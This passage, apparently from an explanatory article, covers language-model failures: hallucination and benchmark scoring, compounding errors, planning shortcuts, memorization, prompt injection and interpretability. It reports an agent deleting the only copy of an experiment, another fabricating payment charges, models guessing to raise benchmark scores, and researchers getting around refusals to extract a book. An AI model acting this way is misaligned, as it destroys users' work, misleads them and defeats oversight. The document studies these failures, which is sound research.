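| Right minus wrong | −56.2 | −4.8 |

In the first test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When prompted to give their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the first test because it declined to answer some questions, not because it was less able to answer correctly.

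The researchers also reviewed ten widely used benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another model grade replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, so a reply with made-up facts could score higher than "I don't know".

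Training on human preferences can also encourage fluent falsehoods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that if the scoring model scores long, confident replies higher than accurate ones, reinforcement learning will move the assistant toward detailed fabrications.

### How a penalty changes the best policy

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

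q − (1 − q) × L

This is above zero only if *q* is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants the model to answer only when it is more than *t* confident should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t). That makes the penalty 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The table shows the expected score of an answer at four levels of confidence.

| Penalty | 30% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
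|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the best policy is to answer every question. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure should decline, and with a penalty of 9, even a model that is 80% sure should decline.

Testers have long used penalties like these, and some national student exams do too. Choosing a penalty is difficult because an invented acronym usually matters much less than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry, or a false answer about medicine, law or voting. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The model can then guess freely when there is no penalty for a mistake and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

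One simple way to reduce hallucinations is to have the model answer twice and decline if its answers disagree. This check was tested on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary scoring, it reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy for all four models, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the check raised all four scores, and Gemini 3 Pro's went from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who judged by accuracy would therefore have rejected a check that improved every model's score under the stated penalty.

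Stating the penalty also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But the models still guessed too much. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

When the stated penalty was zero, the researchers changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of declining. The check won in this case too, which shows that a developer can adapt the method to the scoring, but not that one fixed method wins under every rule.

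### How much do incentives explain?

In theory, a model may give a false answer because it cannot recall the fact or because training rewarded it for guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. Its test compares questions about real but obscure things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest reply to each is different, so the test can study the incentive to guess separately.

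*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports reinforcement learning experiments that rewarded models somewhat for answering "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This supports the view that guessing is partly a trained habit, though it does not show that public leaderboards caused it.

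Benchmarks may discourage caution, but a developer can accept a lower score. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions and had lower accuracy than o4-mini, which is a reason to doubt that leaderboards determine whether models guess.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is limited because users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to follow stated penalties well and still guess too often in ordinary conversation, so tests without a stated penalty remain useful. Sorting replies into right, wrong and declined also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess", and treats a long biography with one mistake the same as one with ten.

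### How often do current models hallucinate?

How often these systems hallucinate depends on the questions and on what counts as a hallucination. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the most widely quoted tests, developed for Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, drawn from academic and industry sources.

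The hallucination rate counts only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and gives the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining. It is easily misread as the share of all answers that were false. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* listed rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis had measured GPT-5.5's accuracy at 57%. If both figures apply to the same version, the 86% covers only the other 43% of questions, so GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%.

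These models' developers face the same popular benchmarks, yet the rates range from 28% to 94%. Scoring rules alone can't explain that gap, so the developers' training choices must matter a great deal.

The best results have improved quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In April 2026 the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. By November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported 4.2% for a Google model that was not yet public, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. At that accuracy, a 4.2% rate means the model gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions. The minimum accuracy matters because a model that declined every question would have a rate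 of zero.

The April and November figures are not strictly comparable. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the test that removed the questions that had become too easy, and most models' overall scores fell as a result. The remaining questions are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

Models still sometimes get easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models answer an easy question correctly on every attempt. The best model scored 92.4%. The standard is demanding because a model with a 99.9% chance of answering a question correctly has only about a 90% chance of doing so a hundred times in a row.

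AA-Omniscience measures what models can answer without tools, so its rates do not apply to a chatbot that searches the web. Search should lower them because it can add facts to the prompt that were missing from the training text, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucinations. It doesn't help with a birthday that nobody has published, and it may not help with counting letters. When a search finds nothing, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess. Kalai and colleagues make the same point in response to the hope that better accuracy will solve the problem.

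### Have the benchmarks changed?

A few evaluations penalize wrong answers. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, used a "net score" that subtracts one point for each wrong answer. AA-Omniscience has a similar overall score, with no penalty for declining to answer. Under both scores, guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% confident.

The change has also reached a general ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations for another 5%. That 5% is enough that, for a model that gets half the questions right and declines the rest, one more guess raises the combined score only if it is more than about 50% likely to be right.

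Another part of the same index, which counts for 10%, still gives credit only for correct answers. It uses a selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In a separate index for models that make decisions, Artificial Analysis uses multiple-choice questions from the same exam and lets the model decline to answer.

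## Which other failures follow from predicting text token by token?

The bound on hallucination holds for any model fitted to text, whatever order it writes in. Two other problems come from writing one token at a time and learning from true preceding text. Errors can build on each other, and training can favor a shortcut over a plan. Language models also lean toward common answers, memorize some passages word for word and may follow instructions hidden in a document, but these weaknesses would probably also affect a system that predicted text in another order.

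### Errors that build on each other

If a model picks a wrong token 1% of the time, the chance that a 200-token answer has no wrong token is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so about 87% of such answers contain an error. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued from this calculation that autoregressive models were doomed, because the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with length.

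The calculation counts every departure from a single correct text as an error, even a synonym, which usually does no harm. It also assumes that the error rate never changes and that mistakes are never corrected. But a model can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. Suppose it makes an error at 1% of steps and, while an error stands, has a 10% chance at each step of finding and repairing it. After 200 steps, the chance that an error still stands is about 9%, compared with 87% if errors were never corrected, and it doesn't rise with more steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from its own model of long runs, in which survival depends mainly on how quickly the system detects errors and recovers. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a model with a 1% error rate has learned its task well, so a separate program that checks each step and backs up may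 still get the right answer out of it.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors matter at only a few tokens. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and propose that the rest become almost fully predictable as the text grows. Concentrating the errors in fewer tokens would not by itself make a text more likely to be error-free. If a 200-token text has two errors on average, and they all fall among its 18 important tokens, the chance of at least one error is still 88%. Their argument also depends on the hypothesis that the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text. They support this with other groups' results but have not measured it themselves.

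The same arithmetic has an optimistic side. If a task succeeds only when every step is right, the longest task that a model completes half the time has about

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps, where *p* is the accuracy per step. That gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that a gain too small to notice on a short test can therefore multiply the length of a feasible task.

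They also tested whether real error rates stay constant. Their task gave the model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, so it needed no outside knowledge or plan. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

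To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at that length when the history was correct, but errors in the history made them less accurate too. The models may be learning in context to imitate the errors in their earlier answers.

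Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may weaken the model's tendency to produce the most likely continuation, or that the model may in effect start afresh each turn because the conversation omits its earlier reasoning. Reasoning also let models finish longer tasks in a single reply. Large models that answered directly could not manage more than six additions, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply roughly one error in 10,000 steps.

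Asking a model the same question several times can reduce errors further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The system asked for each move repeatedly and accepted an answer once it had enough votes. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and its errors are independent, accepting the first answer to get two votes cuts the error rate to about 0.03%, and the chance of at least one error in 200 steps from 87% to 6%. The puzzle suits this method because it has one best move at each point. Voting doesn't correct a mistake that every attempt repeats, such as one caused by a missing fact.

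### Recovery in current agents

Agents, models that carry out a task by taking many actions with software tools, often fail to recover from their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and science, in which people had marked the first mistake. After that mistake, the agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the mistake. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong.

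Task difficulty may explain part of that last figure, since a hard task can produce many errors in a row without one causing the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* raises this problem about observational results in general. The addition experiment avoids it because the researchers chose which answers would be wrong.

Feedback made a large difference to whether agents recovered from mistakes. Programming agents were poor at spotting their own mistakes but often recovered, because errors showed up in the software they worked on. Agents operating a computer were more likely to notice that something was wrong but stay stuck. A passing score can also hide damage. In one run that its benchmark scored as solved, the agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space.

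*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery more directly, on desktop tasks that mostly spanned several applications. Each agent was restarted from its own failed runs, either at the decisive mistake or some steps after it. GPT-5.5 recovered from 21.7% of these states and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. GPT-5.5 completes 85% of the same tasks from a clean start, so its failed runs are the hard cases.

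Most of the decisive mistakes produced no error message. In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records and made up the charges at step 14. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in both a saved memo and a draft post, so correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, and none of the six models recovered without a hint when they took over a run 25 steps after the mistake. Telling the models the location and type of the mistake raised overall recovery by up to 20 percentage points, which suggests that finding an old error is a large part of the difficulty.

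Performance on long tasks does not always decline gradually. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear connection to how full the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) was. A constant error rate per step would not predict this pattern.

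### A shortcut that the correct answer provides

Everything above assumes that the model learned to predict well in the first place. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which teacher forcing prevents that. The model has to find a route through a star-shaped map, which they call a path-star graph. Several arms of equal length leave a central start, and the goal lies at the end of one arm. Here is a map with two arms:

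- 7 → 3 → 12 → 5 → 20
- 7 → 9 → 4 → 8 → 16

The model receives the links in random order, followed by the start (7) and the goal (20). It should write 7, 3, 12, 5, 20.

Under teacher forcing, the training program supplies 7 and 3 before the model predicts 12. Only one link leads outward from 3, so the model can find that link and copy the number at its other end. The same lookup then gives 5 and 20. The model doesn't need to use the goal for any of these predictions.

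The lookup fails for the 3 because two links leave the start and nothing nearby shows which arm is right. A simple solution is to start at 20 and work backward to 5, 12 and 3. The model could have learned those backward steps from the later nodes in the answer, but the lookup soon brings the loss on those nodes close to zero, leaving little error for training to correct.

All the remaining loss is on one token, where guessing between two arms gives a log loss of 0.69. A network that gets only two of the three backward steps right does no better than guessing, so there may be no small change that lowers the loss. With ten candidate operations per backward step, three steps allow 1,000 combinations, and only one works. A path of 20 nodes needs 18 steps, which allow 10¹⁸ combinations.

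Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. They trained networks on 200,000 maps and tested them on new maps of the same shape. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, wrote the whole path correctly.

| Arms | Nodes on the path | Ordinary training | No true nodes supplied | Answer reversed |
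|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, accuracy is about the same as choosing an arm at random. Mamba, a network with a different design from the transformer, failed in the same way. More data of the same kind would not remove the shortcut, because the shortcut fits every map.

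The other columns show tests of the explanation. In the fourth, training replaces the true earlier nodes with placeholders, so the model has to work out the whole path from the map. Without the lookup, GPT-2 Large learned to plan on three of the five kinds of map, though smaller networks trained from scratch mostly could not. In the last column, the model writes the path from goal to start, which makes every step a lookup. The researchers also gave ordinarily trained models the first node of a random arm. The models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal, except on the maps with 20 arms, which were hard even to fit in training.

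The models went wrong when choosing the first node. Once they had the correct one, they stayed accurate even on paths of 40 nodes, so this failure differs from compounding error.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose a similar problem. An author who plans a double agent's betrayal decides on the explanation before writing the betrayal. A model that reads the betrayal first can predict the explanation from it, and may never learn that the author decided on the explanation first. They had not tested very large models, and say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text. Wyatt and colleagues give a simpler everyday example of a token that depends on later ones. A model asked how many words its response contains has to state the number before it has finished writing.

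### What predicting several tokens at once changes

In multi-token prediction, the model still receives the true preceding text but has to predict several future tokens from each position. After 7, it must predict both 3 and 12. It can't look up 12 because it has not yet received the 3.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this on maps with two arms and five nodes on each path. Models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. Training them to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples, even though the finished model still wrote one token at a time.

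They proved how this can happen in a simplified two-layer transformer, on paths of only three nodes. There the extra token is the goal, which is already in the prompt. Predicting it trains the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then learn to look up the node before it. Next-token training mixes the learning signals for the two layers, so neither layer gets a clear signal.

Removing the shortcut explains only part of the benefit of multi-token training. On a map that branches at every node, a simple lookup never works, and models trained on next-token prediction do begin to learn. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, though the gain varied greatly by task. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle where the model sets variables to true or false so that every condition holds, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens. On Countdown, where it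 combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Other experiments had less success. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token models with four prediction heads failed on a map with five arms, but a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several methods of this kind made the model significantly worse at predicting the next token, which is the prediction it uses to generate text.

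Training a model to predict more than one step ahead can also create false links. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. When the model had to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened a link from A to D, which never occurred in the data. This happened because C and D both lead to E, so the training signal for E reached both. On a street map, this error would be a route along a road that doesn't exist.

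Newer models can plan some way ahead without writing anything down. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models only for the first node of the right arm, and counted a model as successful if it did detectably better than chance, even if it didn't solve the maps reliably. A small transformer trained from scratch succeeded with three nodes after the start and failed with four. This is consistent with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, because the shortest paths in their tables had four nodes after the start. Xu and colleagues, however, present their result as a correction to that earlier finding.

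Fine-tuned GPT-4o planned five steps ahead, and GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off and only a few examples in the prompt, planned seven. An enormous increase in size therefore added only a few steps. In earlier work, small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard maps learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead. The obstacle therefore seems to be discovering the method from hard examples alone, whereas ordinary training text also contains easy ones.

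Written reasoning removes most of the difficulty. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write the backward steps before answering, the models solved maps that needed 20 steps, the most tested, after only 20 training updates. A reasoning model can avoid this failure by writing the plan before the answer. Xu and colleagues think this dependence on written steps is useful for safety, because people can read the plan.

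### A pull toward common answers

How common an answer is in ordinary text often affects whether a language model gets it right, even on tasks with exactly one right answer, where this should not matter. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted this effect from the training objective and tested the prediction on five models from 2023 and 2024.

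Their clearest example is a cipher that replaces every letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding it means shifting each letter back, whatever the message is. But by Bayes' rule, the probability a predictor gives to a decoded message is proportional to how well the message fits the cipher text multiplied by how probable the message is in itself. If the model could decode every letter with certainty, the fit to the cipher text would rule out every wrong message. If some uncertainty remains, how probable each message is in itself can determine which one the model chooses.

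GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed" in the test sentence "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons". Suppose the letters make "chanted" 9 times as likely as "changed", but ordinary usage makes "changed" 100 times as likely as "chanted" in that sentence. Multiplying the odds gives "changed" a probability of about 92%. Such an error is hard to catch because the incorrect sentence reads more naturally than the original.

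McCoy and colleagues found the same effect in several tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when the right answer was probable text and when it was improbable text.

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding the 13-letter shift | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The frequency of the task also mattered. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 letters are the most common in web text, and GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages that used them. Its accuracy was below 3% for every other shift, although moving letters by 12 places is no more complicated than moving them by 13. Someone who tested only the common shifts might wrongly conclude that the model could decode shift ciphers in general.

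Similarly, when the models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which people write more often than neighboring numbers. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often a number appears in text than with its size (0.84 versus 0.70 in absolute value). In one example, it miscounted a list of 29 items but correctly counted one of 30.

McCoy and colleagues claim that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models cannot do them. They used simple prompts that did not ask for step-by-step work, which can raise accuracy substantially. They also note that any system that models the distribution of text would probably have the same bias, whether or not it writes from left to right.

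In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview and found that reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The model's accuracy at decoding the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, and at first it seemed to handle rare and common versions equally well. The difference returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking for a reverse alphabetical list of words that all began with "i".

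The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, but it used far more hidden reasoning tokens to do so. It also tended to use more tokens for low-probability answers than for high-probability ones.

o1-preview dates from September 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to models released two years later. One remedy that McCoy and colleagues suggest, running computer code, is now a standard feature of many assistants. A short program shifts letters by 12 places as reliably as by 13. That works only when the task can become a program and the model chooses to write one. Summarizing an unusual contract, where the rare clause may be the one that matters, has no such exact procedure.

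### Text stored word for word

A model sometimes reproduces its training text exactly. Training minimizes log loss, and memorizing a rare passage can reduce that loss. Suppose a web page contains a ten-digit phone number. A model that treats every digit as equally likely has a loss of 2.30 on each digit and 23 on the whole number. The digits follow no pattern, so the model can predict them only by memorizing them. Memorizing a predictable sentence reduces the loss much less, because general knowledge of the language has already removed most of it.

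Some passages appear many times in the training data, such as software licenses, famous speeches and parts of popular novels that people quote all over the web. Each repetition adjusts the parameters in the same direction, making the model more likely to reproduce the passage. A passage that appears once usually has a weaker effect, but a large model can memorize some of those too. Removing duplicates from the training data therefore reduces memorization but doesn't eliminate it.

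Long exact copies are strong evidence that a model has stored the text, because the chance of sampling a passage is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it (the chain rule). If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.5, which would be a good prediction for ordinary prose, the chance of sampling the whole passage is about one in 10¹⁵. That chance rises to 0.5% at 0.9 per token and 61% at 0.99. A model that regularly reproduces such a passage must therefore assign nearly every token a probability close to 1.

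In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the privacy risk by recovering more than 600 memorized passages from GPT-2, including people's names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document. The information was already public, but a model can reproduce it outside its original context, even after the owner has taken the page down.

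Language models memorize some books much more than others, which an average over a whole training set would not show. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter book, but that the models they tested had not memorized most books.

Hosted services can store as much text but output less of it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four services in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost 96% after the researchers got around its refusals. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. These figures do not rank the models by how much they have stored,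 because the researchers used different settings for each service. A low figure may mean that the model stored little of the book or that its safeguards blocked the output. The four models date from 2025, and the results may not apply to their successors.

The legal risk depends partly on whether a model's weights count as a copy of training material. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics, holding that lyrics memorized in a model's parameters were reproductions. The same month, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store its training images. The question matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights receives whatever they contain.

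### Instructions hidden in documents

An assistant that summarizes an e-mail receives at least three kinds of text: the developer's instructions, the user's request and the e-mail. The software joins them into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the continuation from all of it. If the e-mail contains a sentence addressed to the assistant, the model may act on that sentence instead of summarizing it, a failure called prompt injection.

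Older software can reliably prevent data from being run as a command. A program can send a command to a database through one channel and a customer's name through another, so the database never runs the name, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no separate channel for data. Special tokens mark where the user's turn or a retrieved document begins, but the model has to learn what those tokens mean. Developers train models to give a document's contents less authority than the user's request. This training produces a strong tendency, but no part of the network enforces it.

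This weakness is closely tied to a useful ability, in-context learning, which works because any text in the prompt can change what the model does next. A user may want the model to follow a recipe on a web page or the formatting rules in an attached file, so a model that ignored every instruction in a document would be much less helpful. The model therefore has to distinguish instructions that serve the user's request from those that don't, and it can make mistakes.

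*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form of the attack, in which the attacker places text where the model will later read it instead of talking to the model directly. The paper showed that this worked on real products, including the GPT-4-based chat in Microsoft's Bing. A user can be affected without doing anything unusual or seeing anything suspicious.

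The harm depends on what the system can do. A chatbot without tools might produce a misleading summary, while an agent that can read private files and send messages might send the files to a stranger. If an agent obeys a hidden instruction once in 1,000 attempts, and it reads 1,000 documents that each contain one, the chance that it obeys at least one is 63%. An attacker can also try many wordings and keep the one that works best, so a failure rate measured on a fixed set of examples may be too low.

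Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection in databases. It advises them to design systems assuming that some injected instructions will succeed, and to limit what the model can do after it reads text from an untrusted source.

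## How well is the mechanism understood?

Developers know exactly how a hidden instruction reaches a model, because it becomes a sequence of tokens like any other text, but they can't predict from this whether the model will obey it. People who disagree about how well language models are understood often mean different things by "understood", and this section distinguishes four of those meanings.

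- The objective is the quantity that training tries to reduce. In pretraining it is the log loss, which fits on one line.
- The architecture is the fixed arrangement of calculations that turns tokens into probabilities. In a transformer, attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other layers process the information at each token separately.
- The training process is the procedure that sets the parameters, including the choice of data, its order and the size of each step.
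- The learned computation is what the finished network does with a particular prompt, such as whether it adds two numbers or recalls their sum.

Developers know the objective, architecture and training process of their models in detail because they designed them, but they understand only part of the computation the models learn. On the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic publishes its research on the inner workings of networks, the team writes that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

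Full access to a model is not enough to understand its mechanism. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, has 62 layers and represents each token as 5,376 numbers after every layer. Anyone who downloads it can record all 333,312 of these numbers for a single token, but they come without labels. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to biology, where simple evolutionary principles produce complex organisms.

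### The "stochastic parrot" argument

Some critics think we can already learn the most important thing about these systems from their training objective. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021; "stochastic" means random), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described a language model as a program that strings together word forms from its training data according to how they tend to combine, without any reference to meaning.

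Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the idea a year earlier with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has nothing to connect the words to.

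This argument is harder to dismiss than it may look, because it explains why the output is so good. A program that succeeds at predicting human text will write text that seems to come from someone who understands it, whatever happens inside the program. Readers then supply the meaning, as they do with anything they read. So fluent answers can't be evidence of understanding. Many failures also look like what one would expect without understanding, such as when GPT-4 decodes a cipher into a common word instead of the right one.

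Bender and Alex Hanna defended this view again in their book *The AI Con* (2025). Murray Shanahan makes a more moderate case in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024). He argues that when someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon, it answers a different question, namely which words are likely to come next in human text. The two questions are easy to confuse because "Neil Armstrong" is the right reply to both.

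The usual reply is that pretraining does teach a network to predict the next token, but that this doesn't settle what the network learned. By the chain rule, any probability distribution over text can be written as a series of next-token predictions, so the phrase "next-token predictor" covers everything from a table of word pairs to a program that works out each answer. A simple objective can also produce complex mechanisms, as when natural selection favored only reproduction and produced eyes and immune systems. The phrase is also an incomplete description of current assistants, which have been trained with reinforcement learning as well.

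The dispute combines a question about meaning with a question about computation. The first is whether a model's words refer to anything if it has only received text. This question is partly philosophical, and measuring the network is unlikely to settle it. The second is whether the network does more than recombine familiar phrases, which researchers can test.

### Looking for intermediate steps

Lindsey and colleagues ran such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", most of which are inactive at any moment. They labeled features by looking at the texts that activate them, and used these labels to draw a diagram of which features led to a given output. The diagram describes only the imitation, so they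 changed the features inside the original model to see whether its output changed as the diagram predicted.

Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The diagram contained features for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorized a sentence about Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced the capital of another state. The diagram also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both paths at once.

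For 36 + 59, the model estimated the sum as near 92, separately computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and combined the two results to get 95. The feature for adding a final 6 to a final 9 was also active in very different texts. In one list of references, the next token was the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model apparently added 36 to a year ending in 9 to get 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

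When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no sign that it had used this method, which is the one taught in school. They suggest that it had learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add. The parrot argument therefore accounts well for what the model wrote about itself but poorly for how it got the sum.

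These are selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then it revealed only a small fraction of what the model was doing. It also leaves out how the attention layers select which earlier tokens to use.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The same study tested whether a model that writes one token at a time can prepare for a later word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

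Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the couplet's second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, writing most of the line before selecting a word that fitted both the rhyme and the sense. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, which helped set up a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

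In a random sample of 25 poems, activating a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break led the model to end its next line with that word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model wrote about "the peaceful night" without the intervention, but with "green" activated it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

This is good evidence that the model could write toward a chosen word, but it does not show how often the model does so unprompted. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model did not always plan.

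### Do other models do the same?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a strict definition of planning. A model plans only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model both to write that word later and to write earlier words that prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen call the first part forward planning and the second backward planning.

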